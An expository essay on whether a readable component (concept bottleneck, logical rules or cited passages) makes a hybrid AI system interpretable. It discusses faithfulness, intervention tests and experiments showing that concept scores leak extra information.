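# Does Adding a Transparent Component Make a Hybrid AI System Interpretable?

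## Hybrid systems and what it means to explain them

A hybrid AI system combines a neural network, which people cannot read, with a component they can read, such as a list of named concepts, a set of logical rules or a retrieved document. Designers build such systems partly for accuracy and partly for the explanations the readable component provides.

A program that identifies birds from photographs might use a neural network to score a list of attributes and a short formula to turn those scores into a species. Next to the species, it displays the attributes that scored high, such as black wings and medium size, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses to illustrate concept-based explanation. These attributes may be the reason for the answer, as a birdwatcher will assume, but the same display could appear if the landscape behind the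 bird had determined the answer. The birdwatcher can't tell from the display which happened.

The formula and its list of attributes make up a transparent component, meaning a part whose inputs, contents and workings a person can read. The network is an opaque component.

### Three families of hybrid

The bird program is a concept bottleneck model:

> photograph → concept scores (black wings, medium size, …) → species

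Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It consists of two functions. The first, *g*, maps the input *x* to a score for each concept, and the second, *f*, maps the scores to the answer. The prediction is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the input can affect the answer only through the scores. Kumar and colleagues had used the idea to recognise faces in 2009, and Lampert and colleagues had used it to identify animals in the same year, but networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a method that works on almost any network. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a unit differed from its concept's label. They tried this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes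 as concepts, and on 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, where the concepts were ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and the answer was the severity of osteoarthritis.

A neurosymbolic predictor puts explicit rules where the bottleneck model has a learned formula:

> two images of handwritten digits → the digits 4 and 5 → the rule "answer = first digit + second digit" → 9

Attempts to combine neural networks with logic go back decades. This particular task comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, who extended a probabilistic logic language so that a neural network could supply some of its facts. The network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The logic then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that satisfy the rule. For the answer 9 there are ten such pairs, from (0, 9) to (9, 0):

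P(sum = 9) = P(0)·P(9) + P(1)·P(8) + … + P(9)·P(0)

where the first factor in each product refers to the first image and the second factor to the second. A person wrote the rule, and training never alters it. Training changes only the network that reads the digits, and Manhaeve and colleagues trained it on the sums alone, without ever labelling a single digit. This saves a great deal of annotation, though it also leaves room for reasoning shortcuts, in which the network reads the digits wrongly and the sums still come out right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the same two-part structure, a concept extractor followed by an inference layer, in a driving task where the rule tells the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

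Retrieval-augmented generation turns the order around:

> question → retrieved passages → language model → answer with citations

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, trained a retriever to pick the few most relevant to a question, and fed these along with the question to a language model with 400 million parameters. They called the combination a hybrid of parametric memory, which is the knowledge stored in the model's weights during training, and non-parametric memory, which is the collection of passages and can be opened and read by a person. Later systems added citations. GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), backed its answers with verbatim quotations, so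 that a program could confirm that the source contained them and a human could judge whether they supported the answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues built the first automatic benchmark for cited answers. On one of its datasets, even the best models of that year lacked complete citation support half the time.

In the bird classifier and the digit adder, the opaque network comes first and the readable step produces the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the readable passages come in the middle, and an opaque network that also has its own memory writes the final text. That network can therefore give an answer that a reader would not find in the passages. The original system, by Lewis and colleagues, correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

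### Soft and hard scores, and three ways to train

Two design choices in concept models affect what the explanation is worth. The first is the form of the concept score. A soft score is a number such as 0.83, usually the probability that the concept is present, while a hard score is only yes or no. The usual way to get a hard score is to round the probability at 0.5 or, where concepts exclude one another (a wing is red or black), to keep the most probable one. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces soft scores to Koh and colleagues and hard scores to a 2022 proposal that draws the yes or no at random according to the predicted probability.

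The difference matters because a soft score can carry information beyond its concept. Two photographs may both show black wings but score 0.83 and 0.97, and the downstream formula can use that gap if it happens to correlate with the species. Researchers call this leakage. To avoid it, *CB-SLICE* (2026), which uses concepts to explain where a classifier goes wrong, trains its formula on hard scores.

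The other choice is how to train the two halves.

- **Independent** training teaches *f* from the true concept labels that human annotators supplied. In use, *f* receives the predictions of *g* instead.
- **Sequential** training finishes *g* first and then teaches *f* from the scores that *g* produces.
- **Joint** training adjusts both halves at once to minimise the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number that the designer picks.

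As λ shrinks towards zero, joint training turns into the training of an ordinary network that ignores concepts; as it grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues measured all three, alongside an ordinary network:

| Training | Bird species, share wrong | Knee severity, typical error on a scale of 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
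| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task it lowered accuracy by several points, and joint training recovered most of that loss because it lets the network adjust the concept scores to improve the final prediction. That flexibility is also a concern, because errors in predicting the species can then affect what the "black wings" unit learns, which cannot happen under independent or sequential training. For the birds, Koh and colleagues set λ at 0.01, which weights the species far more heavily than any one attribute.

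*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning. But *f* then learns from clean labels and has to work with noisy predictions. The model performs worse as a result in the knee figures, but not in the bird figures.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without being true of the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst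 case, because the judge would have been more careful with no explanation or an obviously silly one.

Asking people whether an explanation looks good, or measuring whether it helps them, therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlighting because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though it would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

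*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, involving citations. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the passage contributed to the answer. If the model answered from its weights and attached a matching passage afterwards, the user would see the same text.

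Hybrids are not automatically exempt from this problem, even though their explanations come from a working part of the system and not from a separate tool applied afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation. They also think that perfect faithfulness is too much to ask and that researchers should measure degrees of it. This seems right for a large opaque network but too lenient for some transparent components, because a weighted sum of concept scores can be stated exactly. How much of the system that statement covers is a separate question.

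### Explaining a component and explaining a system

Suppose the bird program's formula multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results for each species. Anyone with a calculator can redo the sum and confirm that "black wings" contributed more than any other concept. This fully explains the formula but only part of the program, because it leaves out how the network turned several hundred thousand pixels into the number labelled "black wings".

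An experiment by Koh and colleagues gives some idea of how much can hide in that first half. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species its own type of background during training and then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified the species in 48% of test images, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. But its error on the concepts themselves was 6.9%, compared with 3.1% on ordinary photographs. Some of that increase may come from the crude cutting and pasting. The rest suggests that scores with names like "black wings" had come to depend partly on the background, a dependence that inspecting the formula could not reveal.

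Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, find that designers who call their models interpretable tend to constrain one part and leave the rest a black box. Their examples include module networks, which answer a question by composing a small program from steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". The program is easy to follow, but each step is a neural network with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

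The gap can also come after the concepts. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network as *f*, so a doctor can read the ten clinical scores but not how they combine into a grade. Debot and Marra (2025) have terms for these two possibilities in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step from its intermediate quantities to the answer, and representation interpretability if those quantities all have a human meaning. A model can have either without the other. In their example, a simple linear formula takes in several concepts and one extra, unlabelled number. If the network has encoded the answer in that number, a reader can see from the formula where the answer came from but not how the network produced it.

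An explanation of the component therefore explains the system only if four further conditions hold. The symbols must mean what their labels indicate. Nothing outside the component may affect the answer unnoticed. Changes to the component's contents must have the effects the explanation predicts. Finally, a person must be able to use the resulting explanation.

### Intervention as a test

An explanation implies predictions about what would happen if things were different. If black wings were the reason for the answer, then a low score for black wings should produce another species, or at least a less confident answer. A researcher can test this by setting the score low and checking the output. Deliberately changing one part of a system to see how the output changes is called an intervention. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define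 an explanation as faithful, relative to a given set of interventions, if the change in output predicted from the explanation alone matches the actual change within a stated tolerance. They add that training must have prepared the model for the kind of altered state being tested, since otherwise the experiment measures only how the model reacts to a meaningless state.

Researchers use the same test on networks with no readable component. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested an intermediate step but did not establish it. When the experimenters replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed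 to "Sacramento".

Weaker evidence that a system uses a concept can mislead. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Similarly, if a model predicts concepts and an answer separately from the same input, editing the concepts doesn't change the answer, even when the concepts are highly accurate, as Koh and colleagues point out.

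Most of the bottleneck models passed. On the knee x-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. One jointly trained model, with λ set very low, failed because its predictions got slightly worse when it was given the true concept values. It had the same architecture as the others and would have produced the same kind of display.

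Even when a system passes, an intervention on a concept score tests only the path from the score to the answer, not the path from the photograph to the score. In the digit adder, changing the first digit from 4 to 3 always lowers the sum from 9 to 8 because the rule is fixed, even if the network misread every image. The test also doesn't show what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts arthritis partly from swelling. Editing the swelling score would change the prediction, but reducing the swelling in a patient's knee would not cure the arthritis. For citations, the corresponding test is to alter or remove the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires that the passage both support the statement and have a causal effect on it.

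### What people want the explanations for

Building a hybrid system takes extra work, such as labelling the attributes of thousands of birds or writing down traffic rules, and the result is sometimes less accurate than an ordinary network. People accept these drawbacks because they want explanations they can check, correct and act on. A radiologist who sees that the model has misclassified an image artefact as a bone spur can change that one value and get a new grade. The operator of a retrieval system can replace an outdated collection of documents without retraining the model. A lawyer or doctor can open a cited source before relying on an answer.

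Each of these uses depends on faithfulness. The radiologist's correction helps if the grade responds to the bone-spur score as it should, but in the failed knee model it would have done slight harm. New documents are of little use if a language model still answers from what it learned in training. Formal verification perhaps depends on faithfulness most strictly. Engineers may try to prove that a car with a neurosymbolic controller will stop whenever there is a pedestrian, but the proof is about the symbol "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues point out that a network trained only on when to stop may confuse that symbol with "red light", since both lead to the same action. The proof can then succeed without guaranteeing anything about people in the road.

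## The argument from a transparent component to an interpretable system

People who call a hybrid system interpretable often reason that if a person can read the component that produces the answer, they can understand why the system gave it. This inference relies on the four conditions from the previous section, which are the premises of the full argument below.

1. Meaning: the symbols in the transparent component stand for what their labels indicate.
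2. Coverage: nothing affects the output except by way of those symbols.
3. Control: the component's settings and every later step are fixed or visible, so changing the component's contents changes the output as the explanation predicts.
4. Usability: a person can follow the explanation well enough to predict, check or correct the system.
5. Therefore, the explanation taken from the component explains the system.

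The meaning premise justifies ignoring the neural network. A nurse who reads 39 °C on a thermometer doesn't need to know how the sensor works, as long as the reading tracks the patient's temperature. Similarly, someone can accept "black wings" as the reason for an answer without understanding the network that detected them, as long as the score is high when the wings are black and low when they aren't. If other things also raise the score, the explanation still describes the score accurately but no longer reliably describes the bird. The premise can also hold for some inputs but not others, since a network that reliably detects black wings in photographs may not do so in drawings.

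The coverage premise requires that none of the output bypass the symbols. A designer can relax this premise by measuring and reporting how much of the output bypasses them. The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that the explanation accounts for part of the answer.

### One false premise is enough

Each of these imaginary systems violates one premise and satisfies the others.

| False premise | System | What goes wrong |
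|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A bird classifier applies a short, fixed formula to a few scores, but the score labelled "webbed feet" actually detects water. | The display cites the feet of a bird whose feet are out of view. |
| Coverage | A lender adds up points for income and debt by a published formula, then adds a number that a network derives from the applicant's photograph. | A rejected applicant sees the correct points and never learns that the photograph decided the case. |
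| Control | A hospital's rules turn a patient's symptoms into an urgency score, and a network that receives only this score decides who gets a bed. | The network may admit patients at 60 and 80 but not at 70, so nobody can tell what a higher score will do. |
| Usability | A tax office applies 40,000 correct and fixed rules, and a typical decision uses 3,000 of them. | The printout is true and complete, but no taxpayer can find out what would have changed the result. |

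Strictly speaking, nobody can predict a system from a false explanation, so a failure of any premise would also make the explanation less usable. The usability premise is therefore best taken to mean only that the explanation is short and simple enough that a person could follow it if it were true. The bird classifier, the lender and the hospital all satisfy the premise in this sense.

The table shows that no premise follows from the other three, so a designer has to support each one separately. A test that exposes one failure may also miss another. Raising the hospital's urgency score from 60 to 70 exposes the failure in its system, but raising the lender's income points doesn't expose the lender's, because each point still adds exactly what the formula predicts. To find the lender's failure, someone would have to swap the photograph while keeping the income and debt the same.

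Real systems can violate several premises at once. If a network computes the formula's weights from the photograph of a bird and doesn't display them, the control premise fails because the weights are neither fixed nor visible. The coverage premise also fails, because the photograph now affects the answer through the weights as well as the scores.

### Understood parts and an opaque whole

Making every part of a system readable does not guarantee that the system is interpretable. A computer running a neural network is an example. An engineer can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how a compiler turns a Python program into instructions for that processor, and how to write a Python program that trains a neural network, yet still be unable to say why the trained network calls one bird a tern and another a gull.

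The four premises help show where the argument fails. Suppose the engineer printed a record of every transistor that switched while the network classified the photograph. The record would be accurate about the voltages and include everything that affected the answer, and the transistors would behave the same way next time, so it would satisfy meaning, coverage and control. But no one could use it, because it would contain billions of events, none of them about wings. A bottleneck model improves on this record because its symbols are about birds, but it is worse in another respect because one of its parts is a network that nobody understood.

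The same difficulty affects plans to understand a large network by giving each researcher one small circuit, or to supervise a hard task by splitting it into pieces simple enough to check. As the number of pieces grows, combining the findings becomes a larger share of the work. A person could watch a single logic gate the whole time a program ran, confirm that it never malfunctioned, and still not know that the program was stealing passwords.

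An engineer might object that people often build understandable systems out of understandable parts. A chip factory has billions of components and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, but people can maintain and repair both because the parts have good interfaces. A programmer who calls a function to get the size of a file can rely on the function's description and ignore its code, as long as the function does that job and interferes with little else.

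If, as in this reply, designers have to choose interfaces that keep the whole understandable, then readable parts alone do not make it so. The remaining dispute is about how hard it is to keep the whole understandable. Optimists regard this as an engineering task that requires organising a large enough project, and they cite the factory and the kernel as evidence that people know how to do it. Others consider it an open research problem and doubt that anyone understands even these examples well enough to give solid guarantees. The optimists also worry that an equally powerful opaque system might be much easier to build.

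The sceptics seem to have the better case about hybrids. A programmer writes the file-size function to match its description and can inspect the code if the two differ. But the "black wings" score comes from training, and it matches its label only as far as training has succeeded.

### What joint tuning does to modules

Herbert Simon's well-known 1962 parable of two watchmakers illustrates the ideal of separate parts with clean interfaces. Hora and Tempus build watches from 1,000 components, and both have to stop when the telephone rings. Tempus adds components one at a time, so his unfinished watch falls apart with each call. Hora assembles stable units of ten and combines ten of those into a larger unit, so he loses only the unit he is working on, and his business prospers. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, retells the story to argue that complex simulations are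 a different kind of thing, because the usual way of building them destroys the independence of their units.

Climate models are the main example. A general circulation model, which simulates the movement of air and water around the Earth, combines modules for the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. It also contains smaller sub-models for processes too fine for its grid, such as cloud physics. Despite this apparent modularity, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that the complexity of such models makes "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole, extremely difficult or even impossible.

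One of their reasons was that the sub-models interact throughout a run, whereas in a tidy design each would finish its work and pass on a result. Another was that programmers rely on kludges, makeshift fixes that suit the model as it stands. Later code comes to depend on these fixes, which makes them hard to remove.

Lenhard's 2016 paper describes how tuning makes matters worse. Scientists cannot calculate from molecules how much moisture the air takes up, so they represent it with an adjustable parameter and choose a value that makes the whole model match known observations, such as the average cloud cover in the tropics. They take the other parameters as given, including any that are wrong, so a bad value in one module can cancel out a mistake in another, and the model may perform well because of both. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen parameters, most of them without a clear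 physical meaning, and it makes sense only inside the model it was tuned for. Someone with a better theory of clouds may spend years developing a replacement, which must then compete with a well-tuned predecessor.

Lenhard found something similar on a visit to a chemical engineering laboratory. The engineers were using a software package that they knew was of poor quality and whose code they couldn't see. They changed their own code around it until the combined simulation gave the expected results in known cases. These changes had no theoretical justification, and someone reading the engineers' code on its own would have struggled to see what it was for.

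Joint training can do much the same to a concept bottleneck model. Suppose the unit for bill shape is often wrong about terns. Training can reduce the resulting errors in species predictions by shifting the "black wings" score whenever the bird looks like a tern. The unit for black wings keeps its label, but its score now partly compensates for another unit's errors. Climate scientists, however, adjust a small number of parameters with some knowledge of the physics, while training adjusts every weight in a network. On the other hand, the designer of a bottleneck model can limit this drift by raising λ, the weight on concept errors, or avoid it with sequential training.

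Some philosophers think the original claim about climate models was too strong. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that scientists regularly trace errors to particular sub-models. When researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new emissions data, its surface temperatures came out too high. They reran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the cloud components were the main cause.

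O'Loughlin also criticizes the argument itself. Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists had tracked down some errors, which is hard to reconcile with claiming that this is impossible. Their standard is also unclear, since a determined holist could reject any diagnosis by asking whether the clouds caused 50% or 100% of the error. Their evidence comes from projects that compared dozens of models built by different teams. Nobody knew all of those models in detail, which may explain the failures better than the complexity of any single model does.

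One of O'Loughlin's examples is close to the intervention test for explanations. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues found that some of the 15 models they compared implied a flow of ocean heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the models' clouds were the cause, and when they recalculated the flow with cloud corrections taken from observations, it no longer ran the wrong way.

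These cases are good evidence against the claim of impossibility, and Lenhard allows that holism comes in degrees. They give much less support to the inference that a system is understood because one part of it is readable. In both cases, the scientists found the faults by changing something and observing the effect on the larger result, not by reading the cloud code alone.

### A definition that can be tested

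A definition of an interpretable system should therefore include a test of the system's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the company that developed the concept-based language model Steerling-8B, offer one in their 2026 paper. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions, including agreement and validity, the two parts of their definition of faithfulness:

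- Nativeness: the quantities that the explanation cites take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for those interventions.
- Interpretation: the description attached to each quantity accurately states what the quantity encodes.
- Coverage: the cited quantities account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

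Agreement has an exact form. A language model gives each possible next word *y* a raw score, ℓ, which it later converts into a probability. Let Δℓ be the change in this score when someone actually makes the intervention and runs the model again, and let Δ̂ℓ be the change that the explanation alone implies. Agreement then requires

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives the word "goal" a score of 10, and the explanation attributes 4 of this to the concept "sports", 1 to "ambition" and 5 to no concept at all. Removing "sports" should then lower the score by 4. If the score falls by 3.8 instead, the discrepancy is 0.2, which passes if ξ is 0.5 and fails if ξ is 0.1. The named concepts cover half of the score, so the explanation would fail a coverage threshold of 80%. The discrepancy is always zero if the model computes the score by adding up the contributions, as a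 concept bottleneck with an additive formula does.

Exact agreement does not guarantee a complete or useful explanation. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a quantity labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the quantity, even though the label is incomplete. For this reason they group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. They also warn that the remainder can account for most of the prediction, which would leave the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

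The five conditions correspond to the four premises as follows.

| Premise | Closest condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Interpretation | Little; both fail if a label leaves something out. |
| Coverage | Coverage | The premise allows no other influence, while the definition sets a minimum share. |
| Control | Nativeness, agreement, validity | The premise requires later steps to be fixed or visible, while the definition requires their effects to be predictable. |
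| Usability | None | Interpretation concerns single concepts and not the length of the whole explanation. |

The definition is more lenient about control in one way, because an opaque network after the concepts could pass if it happened to respond predictably to every intervention in the chosen set. But the definition is easier to check, because a researcher can measure a change in output without deciding whether a step counts as visible. The lack of a usability condition is a more serious problem. A model could meet all five conditions with an explanation that lists thousands of correctly labelled contributions, which would leave its user in the same position as the taxpayer with 3,000 rules.

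Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to a type of explanation, a set of interventions, a collection of descriptions, a tolerance and a coverage threshold. With a loose enough tolerance and a low enough threshold, even a model that hardly uses its concepts could satisfy agreement and coverage. A claim that a model is inherently interpretable therefore means little until its developers state these choices. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that the definition does not guarantee "total mechanistic transparency". It concerns the answers to specified questions about the output, so a model could meet it without anyone understanding the individual neurons.

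### How much the argument can establish

The modest conclusion is that the component is interpretable, which anyone can check by reading it on its own. The bird formula is interpretable even if the network before it is detecting water, and so are the hospital's rules, even though a network determines how their result is used.

We can conclude that the component explains a particular output only if all four premises hold for that case. An expert can gather evidence that they do by looking at the bird and rerunning the program with a different background.

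A claim that the whole system is interpretable covers every input it will meet in use, including untested ones. If the lender's network adds almost nothing for 95 applicants in 100 and a large penalty for the other five, the published points explain the decision for most people, but the printout doesn't show which applicants are the exceptions. Checking a dozen decisions could easily miss them.

A designer can rule out some failures for all inputs. If a fixed formula receives only the concept scores, and its output is the system's answer, then coverage and control hold for every photograph. Meaning is harder to guarantee this way because it depends on what the network has learned. The evidence for it usually comes from tests on a sample of inputs, and supports the general claim only to the extent that the sample resembles the inputs the system will receive.

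## Concept scores that carry extra information

The network in a concept bottleneck model can get every concept right and still produce scores that stand for more than their labels. Concept accuracy, the share of concepts the network gets right on test photographs, is therefore not enough to show that the model satisfies the meaning premise, though it is the usual evidence.

Suppose a collection contains two bird species, both with wings. A network scores "has wings" at 0.9 for every bird of the first species and 0.8 for every bird of the second. Any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, so the network's concept accuracy is 100%. But a formula that checks whether the score is above 0.85 can also identify the species every time. The display would then give wings as the reason for the answer, even though both species have them.

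### Two forms of leakage

Mutual information makes it possible to say how much extra the score carries. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y, and H(Y | S) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the score S, then

I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

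With two equally common species, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning that the bird has wings doesn't reduce it, so the true concept carries 0 bits about the species. The score identifies the species with certainty, so it carries 1 bit, and that extra bit is leakage. In practice, the scores of two species usually overlap, so the leakage is smaller. If the cut at 0.85 picked the right species 89% of the time, it would carry about half a bit.

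Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, as in the example. In interconcept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does, as when the "black wings" score also reveals the shape of the bill. Both definitions compare the score with the true concept because some of this information is legitimate. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so an accurate score for one necessarily carries some information about the other.

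Joint training encourages both forms because shifting a score to improve the species prediction or make up for another unit's mistakes adds little concept error as long as the score stays on the correct side of 0.5. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that these models lack a true bottleneck because training a unit to predict a concept does not stop it from encoding other information.

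Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the network finds hints of spread in the image, it may encode them in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also overwrite that information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to tumour grade.

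### The first experiments

Two groups demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, with only one of the ten clinical concepts in each model. A single concept carries fairly little information about the severity of arthritis, so these models should have done badly. For comparison, the researchers also trained a predictor on the true value of each concept.

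| Model | Typical error with one concept (range over the ten) | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models predicted severity almost as well from one concept score as from all ten. Whichever concept the score represented, the predictions were much more accurate than that concept's true value alone would allow, so the score must have carried other information about the knee.

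Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each concept score in the bird model. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs, even under independent training. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers themselves suspected that heat-map methods may not suit these models, and because the result has a fairly innocent explanation. In this dataset all birds of one species have the same concept labels, so a network can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour. The score would then be accurate for these 200 species without measuring the colour of the legs in the image.

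They concluded that sequential training gave about the same results as the true concepts, but the sequential models had lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the tenth. The conclusion seemed reasonable because a network that finishes learning the concepts before the second half is trained isn't rewarded for encoding the answer in its concept scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential models do leak extra information through those scores.

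The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images, so the true value of both concepts was always no. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a model using only those true values would be right 50% of the time. The sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time.

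This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no. All the images are on the "not a 4" side, but some look more like a 4 than others and get slightly higher scores. The second network can learn which kinds of digit get which scores. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score tracked the direction in which the images varied most, with a correlation of −0.72. That direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

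Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, illustrated the mechanism with four clusters of points on a plane. Two clusters lie below a boundary and lack the concept, while the other two lie above it and have the concept. Within each pair, one cluster has the answer "no" and the other "yes", so knowing the concept is no help with the answer. But the clusters lie at different distances from the boundary. If the boundary is horizontal and the distances are 2 and 1 below it and 1 and 2 above it, the standard conversion into probabilities gives the following scores:

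| Position | True concept | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | absent | 0.12 | no |
| 1 below | absent | 0.27 | yes |
| 1 above | present | 0.73 | no |
| 2 above | present | 0.88 | yes |

Anyone who sees the score can read off the answer. With points scattered around the four centres, a simple classifier was right 85.6% of the time using soft scores and 49.5% using hard ones. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even experiment, accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

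In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. Each data point came from three independent random numbers, the concepts were whether each number was positive, and the answer was yes if at least two of them were. They then trained a joint bottleneck model with units for only the first two concepts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from these two concepts alone is 75%. A network that received the true values of both concepts reached 75%, while the bottleneck model exceeded 90%.

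The third concept had leaked into the scores for the other two. The researchers tested how well each score ranked data points by a concept it was not supposed to represent. They used AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores had an AUC of about 0.75 for the missing concept. Even in a model with a unit for every concept, each score had an AUC above 0.6 for the other two concepts, although all three were independent in the data.

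### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

If concept scores can carry information beyond what their labels describe, the labels may not matter much to accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an extreme case by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and treating each one as a concept, which an image had if it fell on one side. These concepts had no meaning, but a sequential model could use them to tell odd digits from even ones among images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

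| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

A similar network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. Hard values, which are either yes or no, kept out much of the information. With enough random concepts they also became informative, because many yes-or-no answers together can describe an image quite well even if none of the questions makes sense.

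To avoid the expense of labelling, many recent systems use a language model to list attributes for each class, and a model trained on images and text to score how well each attribute fits a photograph. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared attributes from GPT-3 with strings of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. Birds were classified as accurately with 512 random strings as with 512 GPT-3 attributes, but accuracy with the random strings dropped sharply when only 64 were used.

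Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem that explains the pattern. Image classifiers usually start from a pretrained network that summarises each photograph as a list of *d* numbers. Suppose that a concept layer computes *k* scores from this list, each a weighted sum with random weights that nobody has trained. The theorem concerns how closely a linear formula based on these scores can match any given linear formula based on the original list, whose weights are *w*. On average, the squared error is at most

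λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ_max is a constant that reflects how much the summaries vary between photographs (it has no connection with the λ of joint training). The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as numbers in the summary. The reason is familiar from school algebra, where *d* independent equations are enough to recover *d* unknowns. A formula with that many random scores can in effect undo the concept layer and work from the original summary.

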